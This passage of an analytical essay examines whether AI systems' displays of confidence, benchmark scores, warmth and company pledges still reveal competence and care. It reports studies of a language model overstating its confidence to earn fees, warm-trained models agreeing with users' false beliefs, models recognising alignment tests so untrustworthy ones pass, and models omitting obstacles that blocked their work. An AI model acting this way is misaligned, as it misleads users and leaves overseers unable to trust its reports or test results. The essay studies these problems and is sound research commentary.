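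On Freelancer.com, a polished letter became close to meaningless, while for the admissions officers, a certain kind of polish had come to count against the sender. Such a penalty can discourage imitation only while readers can still recognise it. The penalty also falls unevenly. In 2025, 69% of international applicants sent an AI-written essay, compared with 39% of domestic ones, and AI had improved the international applicants' writing most.

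## What do displays of competence by AI systems still reveal?

In all of those cases a person sent the display and AI helped to write it. AI systems that answer questions or carry out jobs also send displays of their own, most directly by stating how sure they are. If a system puts its chance of being right at 95%, the trustor can compare that estimate of p with their threshold. The estimate helps only if it is accurate and the system reports it faithfully. Researchers have worked a lot on accuracy, which they call calibration. A calibrated system is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) assume perfect calibration and ask whether a system would still report its true chance of being right.

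### Why an agent that earns fees overstates its confidence

The game is played by a user, say a software engineer, and an AI agent. The engineer has a series of jobs. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the agent to try it for a fee worth less than that effort. The agent earns the fee whether it succeeds or fails. Before each job, it learns whether its chance of success is high (an easy job) or low (a hard one), then reports either high or low confidence to the engineer.

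Suppose a finished job is worth 10 to the engineer, her own effort costs 4 and the agent's fee is 1. Delegating saves her 3 if the agent succeeds. If it fails, she loses the fee and the 6 she would have netted by doing the job herself, a total of 7. Her trust threshold is therefore 7/(3 + 7), and she should delegate only when the chance of success is at least 70%.

The agent has two hidden properties, ability and honesty. A more able agent finds more of the jobs easy. An honest agent always reports what it sees, while a strategic one sends whichever report will bring in the most fees over time. The engineer has to judge both properties from the same evidence, and one observation can raise one estimate while lowering the other. If strategic agents tend to report high, for example, a low report makes it more likely that the agent is honest and less likely that it is able.

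Someone who does a job herself instead of delegating it to an AI agent never finds out whether the agent would have failed, just as a bird that avoids striped insects never finds out which ones were harmless hoverflies. A strategic agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by reporting low confidence so that it isn't given the job.

In the last round of the game, agents have no record left to protect, so where reports matter, strategic agents report high on every job. Whether the engineer should still rely on a high report depends on the mix of honest and strategic agents. Suppose that agents succeed at 90% of easy jobs and 30% of hard ones, that half of all jobs are easy, and that 60% of agents are honest. Out of 100 jobs, agents report high on the 50 easy ones and on the 20 hard ones that go to strategic agents. They would succeed at 45 of the easy jobs and 6 of the hard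 ones, or 73% of the 70, so the engineer should delegate when the report is high. If only 40% of agents are honest, strategic agents report high on 30 hard jobs, the success rate drops to 67.5%, and she should do every job herself.

Arghal and colleagues call these two regions conditional trust and distrust. In a third region, blind trust, agents have such a strong reputation for ability that the user may delegate to them whatever they report. This is the kind of pooling in which the user still trusts the agents, but the signal has no effect on that trust.

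No equilibrium has fully honest reporting. Suppose the engineer believed that every agent was reporting honestly. She would take a high report to mean an easy job and blame any failure on the one-in-ten chance of bad luck. Bluffing would then earn a fee without hurting an agent's reputation, so strategic agents would bluff and her belief would be wrong. In terms of the earlier trust game, a high report carries no penalty of its own, so only the user's suspicion can deter imitation.

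When there is another round, a bluff can cost the agent its next fee. If one failure would lose the user's trust, a bluff on a hard job loses the next fee 70% of the time in this example. The agent then bluffs on every hard job if it values the present fee at more than 70% of the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard jobs, just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about trusting it again. Among agents this patient, the degree of patience affects how often the user forgives a failure but not how often the agent bluffs. Similarly, in the trust game, cheaper imitation reduced trust but left the share of imitators at 75%. If the agent's reputation is good enough to survive a failure, the agent always bluffs, because the user will blame bad luck.

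### What a language model did in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent, under 100 combinations of reputation and patience. They told it its true chance of success on each job, so a false report couldn't come from misjudging its own ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the jobs it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the others. A high report from an honest agent would mean the job was easy, but one from this model multiplies the odds that the job is easy by only 98/56, or 1.75.

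The model bluffed in 72% of the cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always bluff. Its stated expectations explain much of the gap. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would act on a high report, when the user was certain to do so. A model that predicted the user better would presumably bluff more.

The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions, without telling it its chances. When they asked how sure it was, its confidence averaged 82% and it got 73% of the answers right. In the game, this gap grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. On average, it was 28.5 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident inside it. When the model reported confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of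 the time outside the game and 74% inside it. The reported figures averaged nearly the same in both cases, so a user who saw only the figure could not tell which situation they were in.

A user who takes this model's reports at face value loses 68% of the gain that an honest agent would bring over doing every job alone. A sophisticated user, who knows exactly how often the model bluffs, still loses about 48% of that gain, or 71% as much as the first user, because she can discount all high reports but can't pick out the false ones.

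A larger share of able agents reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, a user who takes reports at face value is better off with an agent than without one only if more than 64% of the agents are able. Even when all of them are able, she loses 36% of the gain. Suspicion can also leave a user worse off. Once more than 73% of the agents are able, the credulous user does better than a sophisticated one who started with too low an opinion of them.

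These percentages depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, and the user in the game was a formula, not a person. The researchers also told the model about its fee when they described the game to it. An ordinary chatbot gets no such description, so the incentive would have to come from its training, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that hurried evaluators accepted.

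### How often leading models guess

A system can also show doubt by declining to answer, so an outright answer is itself a display of competence. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models give such answers when they shouldn't, using difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The firm takes the questions a model fails to get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guess rate" describes it better.

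Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

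Astra's 59% is closer to b in Bayes' rule, the rate at which the display appears when the competence behind it is missing, than to the share of its answers that are wrong. The other rate, a, is 1 because a model has to answer a question to get it right. An outright answer from Argon therefore multiplies the odds that the model is right by 25, and one from GPT-6.2 Astra multiplies them by 1.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had brought the rate down from 92% to 51%. At 92% the multiplier is 1.09, so an outright answer was almost no evidence that the model was right.

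The share of answers that are wrong also depends on how much a model knows. The missing figures for the two Claude models are calculated from the firm's published net score, which is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong. The table shows rounded outcomes per 100 questions. Its last column shows the net result for a trustor who relies on every outright answer, gaining 1 from each right one and losing 4 from each wrong one.

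| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guess rate | Outright answers that are right | Result at stakes of four to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% | +40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 92% | +38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 79% | −3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 76% | −20 |

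Among these four models, those that got more right also guessed more. Someone with nothing to lose from a wrong answer should prefer Fable 5.1, while someone with stakes of four to one should prefer either Gemini model and not rely on either Claude model for questions like these. GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-highest share right, after the newer Claude Fable 5.2. It would have to get at least 70% right for its outright answers to clear the 80% threshold.

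The settings matter when comparing these figures, because the firm ran the Gemini models at high effort, which was Argon's top setting, and the others at maximum effort. The questions are also unusually hard, because the firm removed those that most models could answer. Since the test measures recall, a chatbot that looks things up may guess less.

Ordinary tests may have encouraged the habit. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading right answers without penalising wrong ones rewards models, and the companies training them, for attempting every question. On such a test, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing. Under the net score it loses 0.6, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A user for whom a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good would want an answer only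 when that chance is above 80%, so even the net score rewards some answers that this user would be better off without.

Overall rankings barely reflect any of this. The firm's Intelligence Index combines nine tests, and the guess rate makes up 5% of it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If that part is 100 minus the rate, the difference between 59% and 4% changes the index by less than 3 points. GPT-6.2 Astra, in second place, was about 12 points ahead of Argon. A high rank is therefore good evidence that a model can do difficult things, but poor evidence that it will decline when it should.

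### Skills that agents advertise to other agents

AI agents now hand parts of their work to other agents, which they choose by reading lists of skills. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a "card" listing its skills. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the format of its requests and results. Mittal points out that these listings explain how to call a tool but have no place for how often the result is right, what evidence supports the claim or when anyone last checked it. A skill is either on the list or not, so reliable and unreliable agents publish the same claim.

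In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing a contract passes the indemnity clauses to another agent that lists such work as a skill. The second agent runs on a cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track who indemnifies whom. It returns a tidy but wrong summary with no error message, and the first agent copies the mistake into its report.

Such errors compound when agents delegate in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and every step has to be right, the final result is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). To reach 80% overall, each agent would have to be right about 93% of the time. This assumes that the agents fail independently. Mittal notes that agents with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs, which would raise the chain's accuracy above 61%, up to 85% if their failures coincide completely. But a second agent's agreement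 would then be weaker evidence that the first is right.

The argument builds on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the market for bad used cars, or "lemons". Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average and leads more owners to withdraw. Reliable agents could disappear from a network in the same way if their developers can earn more elsewhere. The share of trustworthy senders stayed fixed in the earlier examples of the trust game, but here the uninformative display also lowers that share.

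Mittal supports the argument with a simulation rather than measurements of real agents. Half the simulated providers start out reliable and almost none remain so after a few rounds, but Mittal chose the reliabilities (55% and 92%) and the rules. The proof also assumes that callers know only what is in the listing. A caller that has used an agent before and could check its work knows more, and Mittal's proposed remedies would give strangers similar evidence. The argument is probably strongest for first contacts between agents and for work whose failures nobody notices. The Confidence Game is more optimistic in this respect because its user, unlike the contract agent's caller, always finds out whether a delegated job succeeded.

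### What benchmark scores still separate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading the results. A benchmark score should be harder to imitate than a listed skill, since a model has to do the tasks to earn it. Scores can still stop separating models if all the good ones reach the top of the scale, or if developers raise scores without improving the underlying ability.

The strongest AI systems now score near the maximum on some hard tests, so those tests can't show that a later model is much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which covers hacking. This is the benign kind of pooling, and the tests still separate the strongest models from weak ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists several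 well-known tests as legacy evaluations, including GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which people with doctorates in the field score 65%.

Raising a benchmark score without improving the underlying ability mainly takes money. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that pushing scores up is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for designing meaningful tests. If so, the cost of imitation may keep out small firms more effectively than unreliable models, which is the opposite of what the trust game requires.

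Testers have responded by keeping questions or answers private, and since October 2026 such tests have made up 60% of the Intelligence Index. With the October revision, the gap between the best model overall and the best with freely downloadable weights grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of downloadable models may have trained them towards the public tests. But the firm also replaced several tests with harder ones, and the downloadable models may be weaker at those.

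The factual-recall test allows a cleaner comparison because it has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the models should have done better on them. On this test, at least, the public score was as good a guide as the private one.

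Private questions stop a model from learning the answers in advance, but the model can still learn what graders like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also writes that users' reactions were mostly negative despite the model's high intelligence. This is one commentator's reading of early reactions, and people who dislike a new model may be more likely to post about it.

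The firm's own results for GPT-6.2 Sol are firmer evidence of a gap between headline scores and useful work. Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on a separate index for coding agents. The drop came from a test of answering questions about code, where Sol was more likely to leave out key facts. A user who doesn't already know those facts would have trouble noticing the omission.

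Harder private tests can also be less precise because they tend to be small. The index now includes 40 difficult physics problems. A model that can solve half of all such problems would score at least ten points too high or too low on a set of 40 about a quarter of the time, depending on which problems were chosen. On a test of 1,000 questions, its score would almost never be off by five points.

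The overall index still clearly separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62, and Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, scores 36. Near the top, the order depends on which tests the index includes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on 30 September. Four weeks later, on the revised index, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57. A hospital or law firm choosing between two such models would learn more from the one or two component tests closest to its own work, and from running them at the effort setting it plans to pay for.

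## What do displays of care by AI systems and their makers still reveal?

A hospital that knows which of two models is more capable still needs to know whether that model will serve its patients or merely please them. Care means giving weight to the interests of the person who relies on the system. Liao and Sundar treat benevolent intention as a separate basis for trust, alongside ability and the integrity of the process behind a system. Intention is harder to check than ability, because a flattering answer may please the person it harms. People deciding whether to trust a system therefore rely on what they can see, such as a kind manner, good conduct in safety tests or a company's public promises.

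### What warmth costs in accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions. Warmth in this sense is a trust signal, and it is easy to produce. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

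The team asked each model the same questions before and after this training, with 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Error rates for the warm versions were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4.

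The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question, and was about 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In one example, a dejected user asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the user, and the warm one agrees.

A buyer relying on standard tests would have had no warning. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and a mathematics test, and the smallest did worse on one of the two.

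### Is warmth a bad sign or no sign at all?

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* first appeared in 2025. The title of the *Nature* version uses "can" instead of "makes", and it is still disputed whether warmth causes the loss of reliability.

To separate the effect of tone from that of retraining, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with concise, neutral replies. These cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the original models to 13 points better. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warm training should instead be compared with training on the original replies, which have no special tone. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations, using both the original replies and warm ones. Reliability fell about as much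 with the original replies as with the warm ones, and sometimes more. A DeepSeek model's score on general knowledge dropped from 49% to 35% after training on the original replies and to 44% after warm training. The paper attributes the declines to the mismatch between casual chat and factual questions.

Both results may be right. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and heavier retraining could do enough damage to hide the effect of tone. Their second experiment also suggests that warmth is partly to blame. They built a smaller training set that matched the tasks in their tests, and wrote the answers either warmly throughout or in a tone that suited each subject. On a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state as their beliefs, the uniformly warm models were honest in 27%, 22% and 55% of cases, and the models with a fitted tone in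 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has only 125 items, so the smallest of these gaps could be chance, and in the first experiment the warm models did better on it than the toneless ones.

The two papers agree that a developer can choose how to add warmth. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it did better than under any other instruction.

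Uniform warmth in AI systems nearly reverses the cost condition for separation in the trust game. It costs almost nothing for a developer who doesn't mind errors, while a careful developer must either accept some errors or pay for finer training. These costs wouldn't deter a careless developer from making its system sound kind.

How much warmth should count against a system depends on which systems the trustor is comparing. Suppose a plain model gets 20% of answers wrong and a warm version of it gets 27.4% wrong. A trustor who requires 80% accuracy should rely on the plain model, which just meets that threshold, and decline the warm one. If the two supply equal numbers of answers, learning that an answer is warm multiplies the odds that it is right by about 0.82, so warmth counts mildly against it. But users choose between different companies' products, and a warm model that got 12% wrong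 before it was made warm would still beat the plain one. Across the market, warmth is probably almost uninformative about accuracy. It deserves more suspicion when a warm system agrees with something an upset user has just said.

Studies also differ on whether training for warmth makes models less safe. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that it weakens resistance to adversarial prompts, which try to draw out harmful behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

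### Empathy from a known machine

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) found this pattern across four studies in which participants knew whether a message came from a human or an AI. In the first study, 152 people imagined twenty painful situations, such as arriving to see a father who had died in the night. For each situation, they chose a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". Student research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the others.

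Participants chose the human deck more often, but when they chose the AI deck, they rated its replies higher, felt more heard and thought more effort had gone into them. A later study in the series used human replies selected for quality, some written by trained crisis responders, and another used people's own troubles instead of imagined ones. One weakness is that people rated only the replies they had chosen, so those who most dislike AI empathy contributed few ratings of it.

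Other experiments kept the words the same and varied the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 people. Readers found a message more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had sent it. Most of the difference came from replies that stressed shared feeling and care, the claims an AI system is least able to back up.

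In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice, regardless of how the advice was labelled. However, 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains the pattern as two separate judgments, one about the response and one about its source. Signalling theory gives a reason to separate them. A friend who writes a thoughtful message spends time they could have spent on someone else, so the message is evidence that they care about the recipient. A chatbot can produce the same message for anyone with almost no effort. People who rate the message lower when they learn it came from a chatbot are therefore reading the evidence about right, even though they overestimate the effort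 behind it.

Whether this matters depends on what people want from the message. Someone who wants comfort and feels better after reading it has got what they came for. But the value of advice depends on something the reader can't see. These studies measured comfort and choice, so they don't show whether feeling heard makes people more likely to follow bad advice.

Rubin and colleagues found that participants also felt less empathy and support in a person's message when they suspected that person of having used AI. People who took the trouble to write their own messages got less credit for it, as did the freelancers who still wrote their own letters.

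### Tests that a system can recognise

The models Ibrahim trained to be warm kept their benchmark scores but gave worse answers to sad users, so a test can miss a fault just because the test differs from ordinary use. This problem is worse when the system can detect the difference.

An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Testers often give it a simulated job with an opportunity to misbehave, such as a deadline it could meet by faking a result. A trustworthy system gives up nothing by behaving well. An untrustworthy system that can't tell a test from real work would have to behave well everywhere to pass, and it would then do no harm. One that can tell the difference has to behave well only during the test, so it gives up almost nothing by passing.

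An AI system could, without scheming, behave carefully when tested and less carefully elsewhere. Training may reward careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, and the habit may not carry over to other situations.

Suppose an untrustworthy system misbehaves in 10% of the tempting situations that it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. Let r be the share of tests it recognises. It then fails any one test with probability 0.1(1 − r), and it passes fifty in a row with probability

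(1 − 0.1(1 − r))⁵⁰.

If trustworthy systems always pass, and 60% of all systems are trustworthy, recognition affects the value of a clean record as follows.

| Share of tests recognised | Untrustworthy systems that pass all 50 | Chance that a system with a clean record is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 8% | 95% |
| 90% | 61% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

A trustor with a threshold of 80% can use the record only in the top two rows. More testing can help. Even at 90% recognition, fewer than 1% of untrustworthy systems would pass 500 tests, provided that a system recognises each test independently of the others. If instead half of the untrustworthy systems recognise every test and the other half recognise none, the first half will pass any number of similar tests, and a clean record can never raise the estimate above 75%.

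The results OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, show this effect. The model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, OpenAI also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

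Those two findings are hard to interpret together. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises 20% of tests and behaves well in those, so testers see it misbehave 8% of the time. If the next version misbehaves half as often and recognises the same share of tests, testers will see 4%. They will also see 4% if the new version behaves no better but recognises 60% of tests. The improvement OpenAI reports may well be real, but a lower count of improper actions isn't enough to show that.

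A trustworthy system may recognise every test and behave the same way regardless, so recognition makes a good result less informative without making the system more suspect. Bad results remain informative, because a system has no obvious reason to misbehave only when it thinks someone is looking. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A trustor can believe these results. Conduct in ordinary use is better evidence of trustworthiness than conduct in tests, provided somebody examines it.

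### A pledge that every firm signs

Companies also display care, most publicly by making promises. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

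The verbs in the declaration vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They merely "acknowledge" the danger that others will strip out a model's safeguards, and "recognize the importance" of sound internal governance. The text sets no deadlines, and Stanciuc says there are no shared risk limits. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

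Both careful and careless firms give up little by signing. A careful firm presumably does most of these things already, and a careless one can argue later that an outside evaluation wasn't appropriate. Both sign, so the ratio a/b is 1, and a trustor choosing between two signatories learns nothing about which is more careful. Rosenstock makes the general point that statements of ethical commitment signal good intent only if the firms that make them also tend to behave well.

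Some firms didn't sign, but a firm may stay away for legal or political reasons. Google's absence is weak evidence that it cares less, since within a month it had signed another set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether those ten principles bind anyone. A firm that refuses to promise what it doesn't intend to do is also more honest than one that signs and doesn't follow through.

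Signatories could be ranked by whether they keep their promises. Suppose a pledge contains eight specific promises, and careful firms keep each one 90% of the time and careless firms 50% of the time. About 81% of careful firms would keep at least seven, compared with 3.5% of careless ones. A record that good multiplies the odds that a firm is careful by 23, whereas signing the pledge left those odds unchanged. This works only if outsiders can tell whether a promise was kept, and the phrase "where appropriate" makes that very difficult. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian version of the same passage omits the word.

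### Can a shared pledge still improve conduct?

Defenders of such pledges can reply that the pledges were never meant to rank firms. A promise gives critics, customers and regulators something to hold a firm to, and that can change the firm's behavior even if signing reveals nothing about the firm.

Suppose a careless firm gains 1 from being trusted, loses 0.4 by keeping its pledge, and loses 2 if it is exposed for breaking it. If outsiders discover one breach in ten, the expected loss from breaking the pledge is 0.2, so the firm signs and breaks it. If they discover three in ten, the expected loss is 0.6, so the firm signs and complies. Every firm signs in both cases, so outsiders can't use the signature to tell careful firms from careless ones. But in the second case careless firms also comply, which makes it safer to rely on any signer. This resembles the benign pooling that occurs when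 nearly all systems become reliable.

The outcome then depends on the chance of discovery and how much a firm would lose if exposed, and parts of the Paris text could raise both. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to notice a firm that had published nothing. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government that writes such standards can make a vague promise definite.

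A shared pledge may also help firms that want to be careful but fear losing ground to rivals that aren't. Rosenstock describes this as a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies can't afford better practices alone, and suggests that signals of cooperative intent can help solve it. Each firm can adopt expensive practices more safely if it expects the others to do the same. But firms could lose that expectation if one rival openly broke the pledge without consequences.

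Penalties for firms caught breaking their promises are weak so far. Neither Stanciuc's report nor the text of the Paris Call mentions a penalty for breaking the Call. Separate promises to the White House now have deadlines, including one for firms to have internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, but LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to firms that miss it. A deadline does at least let outsiders see who kept the promise, which they cannot do with a commitment to act where appropriate.

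## How do people react when unreliable AI systems become common?

In the trust game, trustors know roughly what share of the senders showing a signal are imitators, and they stop relying on the signal once that share passes their limit. Caged starlings behaved somewhat similarly, and employers with hiring experience partly adjusted when tailored letters lost their value. People choosing among AI systems usually have less information, since nobody tells them how many of the systems are unreliable.

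In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market to see how people react when some AI systems are unreliable. Each of 330 people recruited online made thirty decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

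Some participants faced three bad systems out of ten, others six and others nine. They knew the share of bad systems stayed the same throughout, but not what it was. Ten new systems appeared for every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

### What a rational chooser would do

Earlier research suggested that people get about 55% of such questions right, so answering alone earns 16.5 coins on average. Relying on a good system earns 27 coins, or 10.5 more, while relying on a bad one earns 4.5, or 12 less. Delegating is therefore the better choice only when the probability that the system is good exceeds 12/22.5, or about 53%. A rational chooser with no other information should delegate when three systems are bad and answer alone when six or nine are.

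Some participants also saw a test score for each system. Every good system had a high score, and so did a third of the bad ones, so a high score tripled the odds that a system was good. With six bad systems, four good systems and two bad ones had high scores, so a high-scoring system was good with probability 4/6, which is above the threshold. With nine bad systems, that probability was only 1/4.

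| Bad systems out of ten | A random system is right | A system with a high score is right | Best choice without scores | Best choice with scores | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | Delegate | Delegate | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Answer alone | Delegate | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | Answer alone | Answer alone | 33% |

The last column combines the groups with and without scores, which delegated about equally often.

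### Too little trust, then too much

People responded to the number of bad systems, but much less than they should have. When only three were bad, they turned down help on 40% of decisions. When nine were bad, they still delegated a third of their decisions, although a randomly chosen system did worse than a coin toss on the yes-or-no questions.

Differences in ability explain some of this. A participant who judges loans correctly 75% of the time should answer alone even if only three systems are bad, and people who outperformed the AI systems on loans and hotel reviews tended to delegate less. But almost nobody does as badly as the pool with nine bad systems, so almost everyone facing it should have stopped delegating after a few tries.

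Participants could have learned a lot about the pool of AI systems from a few tries. Someone who delegates ten decisions and gets two right answers has seen a result that is more than 100 times as likely with nine bad systems as with three. Yet among people who saw no scores, the odds of delegating rose by only about 2.5% per decision when three systems were bad, and fell by about 1.5% per decision when nine were. Participants' guesses of how many systems were bad were too high when bad systems were rare and too low when they were common, and these guesses barely improved. People who answered a question themselves never saw what an AI system would have said, so those who gave up on a mostly good pool could not discover their mistake.

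Over ten decisions, people who were shown the scores earned 36 more coins than people who weren't when three systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. With nine bad systems they earned 8 more, which could be chance. The figures suggest that scores made up about two thirds of the loss when the number of bad systems doubled from three to six, although Erlei and colleagues say that scores offset the doubling. Without scores, people earned 39 fewer coins with six bad systems than with three. People with scores and six bad systems still earned 14 fewer than people with no scores and three bad systems.

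The whole gain came from people choosing better systems. With six bad systems, a rational chooser would never delegate without the scores and always delegate with them, but people delegated about as often either way.

Another thirty people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but a rating of each system's training data let them identify the good one with certainty. They still delegated only 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. With so few people and so little money at stake, some may have liked answering the questions themselves.

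The bad systems in this market were unusually bad. A real product that is right 70% of the time when its users need 90% would be much harder to recognize as unreliable, so people may learn even more slowly outside the laboratory.

### How slowly do people change their minds?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how people update their beliefs about an AI assistant's reliability. A simulated assistant helped 240 people with ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, and was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. After each question, participants saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, even if they had answered alone. They then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next question right.

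Bayes' rule says how far each estimate should move. If m is the current estimate and f is 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, the estimate should change by

(f − m) / (n + t),

where t is the number of answers seen so far and n is the number of answers that the person's opening estimate is worth. Biswas and colleagues worked out n by asking people in advance how one right or one wrong answer would change their minds.

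Suppose someone initially expects an AI system to answer 70% of questions correctly, and gives that estimate as much weight as five observed answers. If the AI then gets three of ten grammar questions right, the estimate should fall to (3.5 + 3)/15, or 43%. On average, people changed their estimates only about half as much as this rule requires, which would leave this person at 57%. If they get half of the questions right on their own, they should now answer alone, but they will keep delegating.

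When people learn slowly, their first impressions also last longer, and those impressions varied a lot. People's opening estimates were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

Impressions also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. But participants couldn't have known that, and a real system that is bad at planning trips may well be bad at other things.

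People can also blame one AI system for what another did. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that one AI system's harmful conduct lowered people's opinion of AI systems in general. In its second experiment, with 684 people and a named wrongdoer, a human's harmful conduct had no such effect on opinions of other humans. A careful developer may therefore lose users because another developer was careless, even if their products have little in common.

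### When the trustworthy get lumped in with the rest

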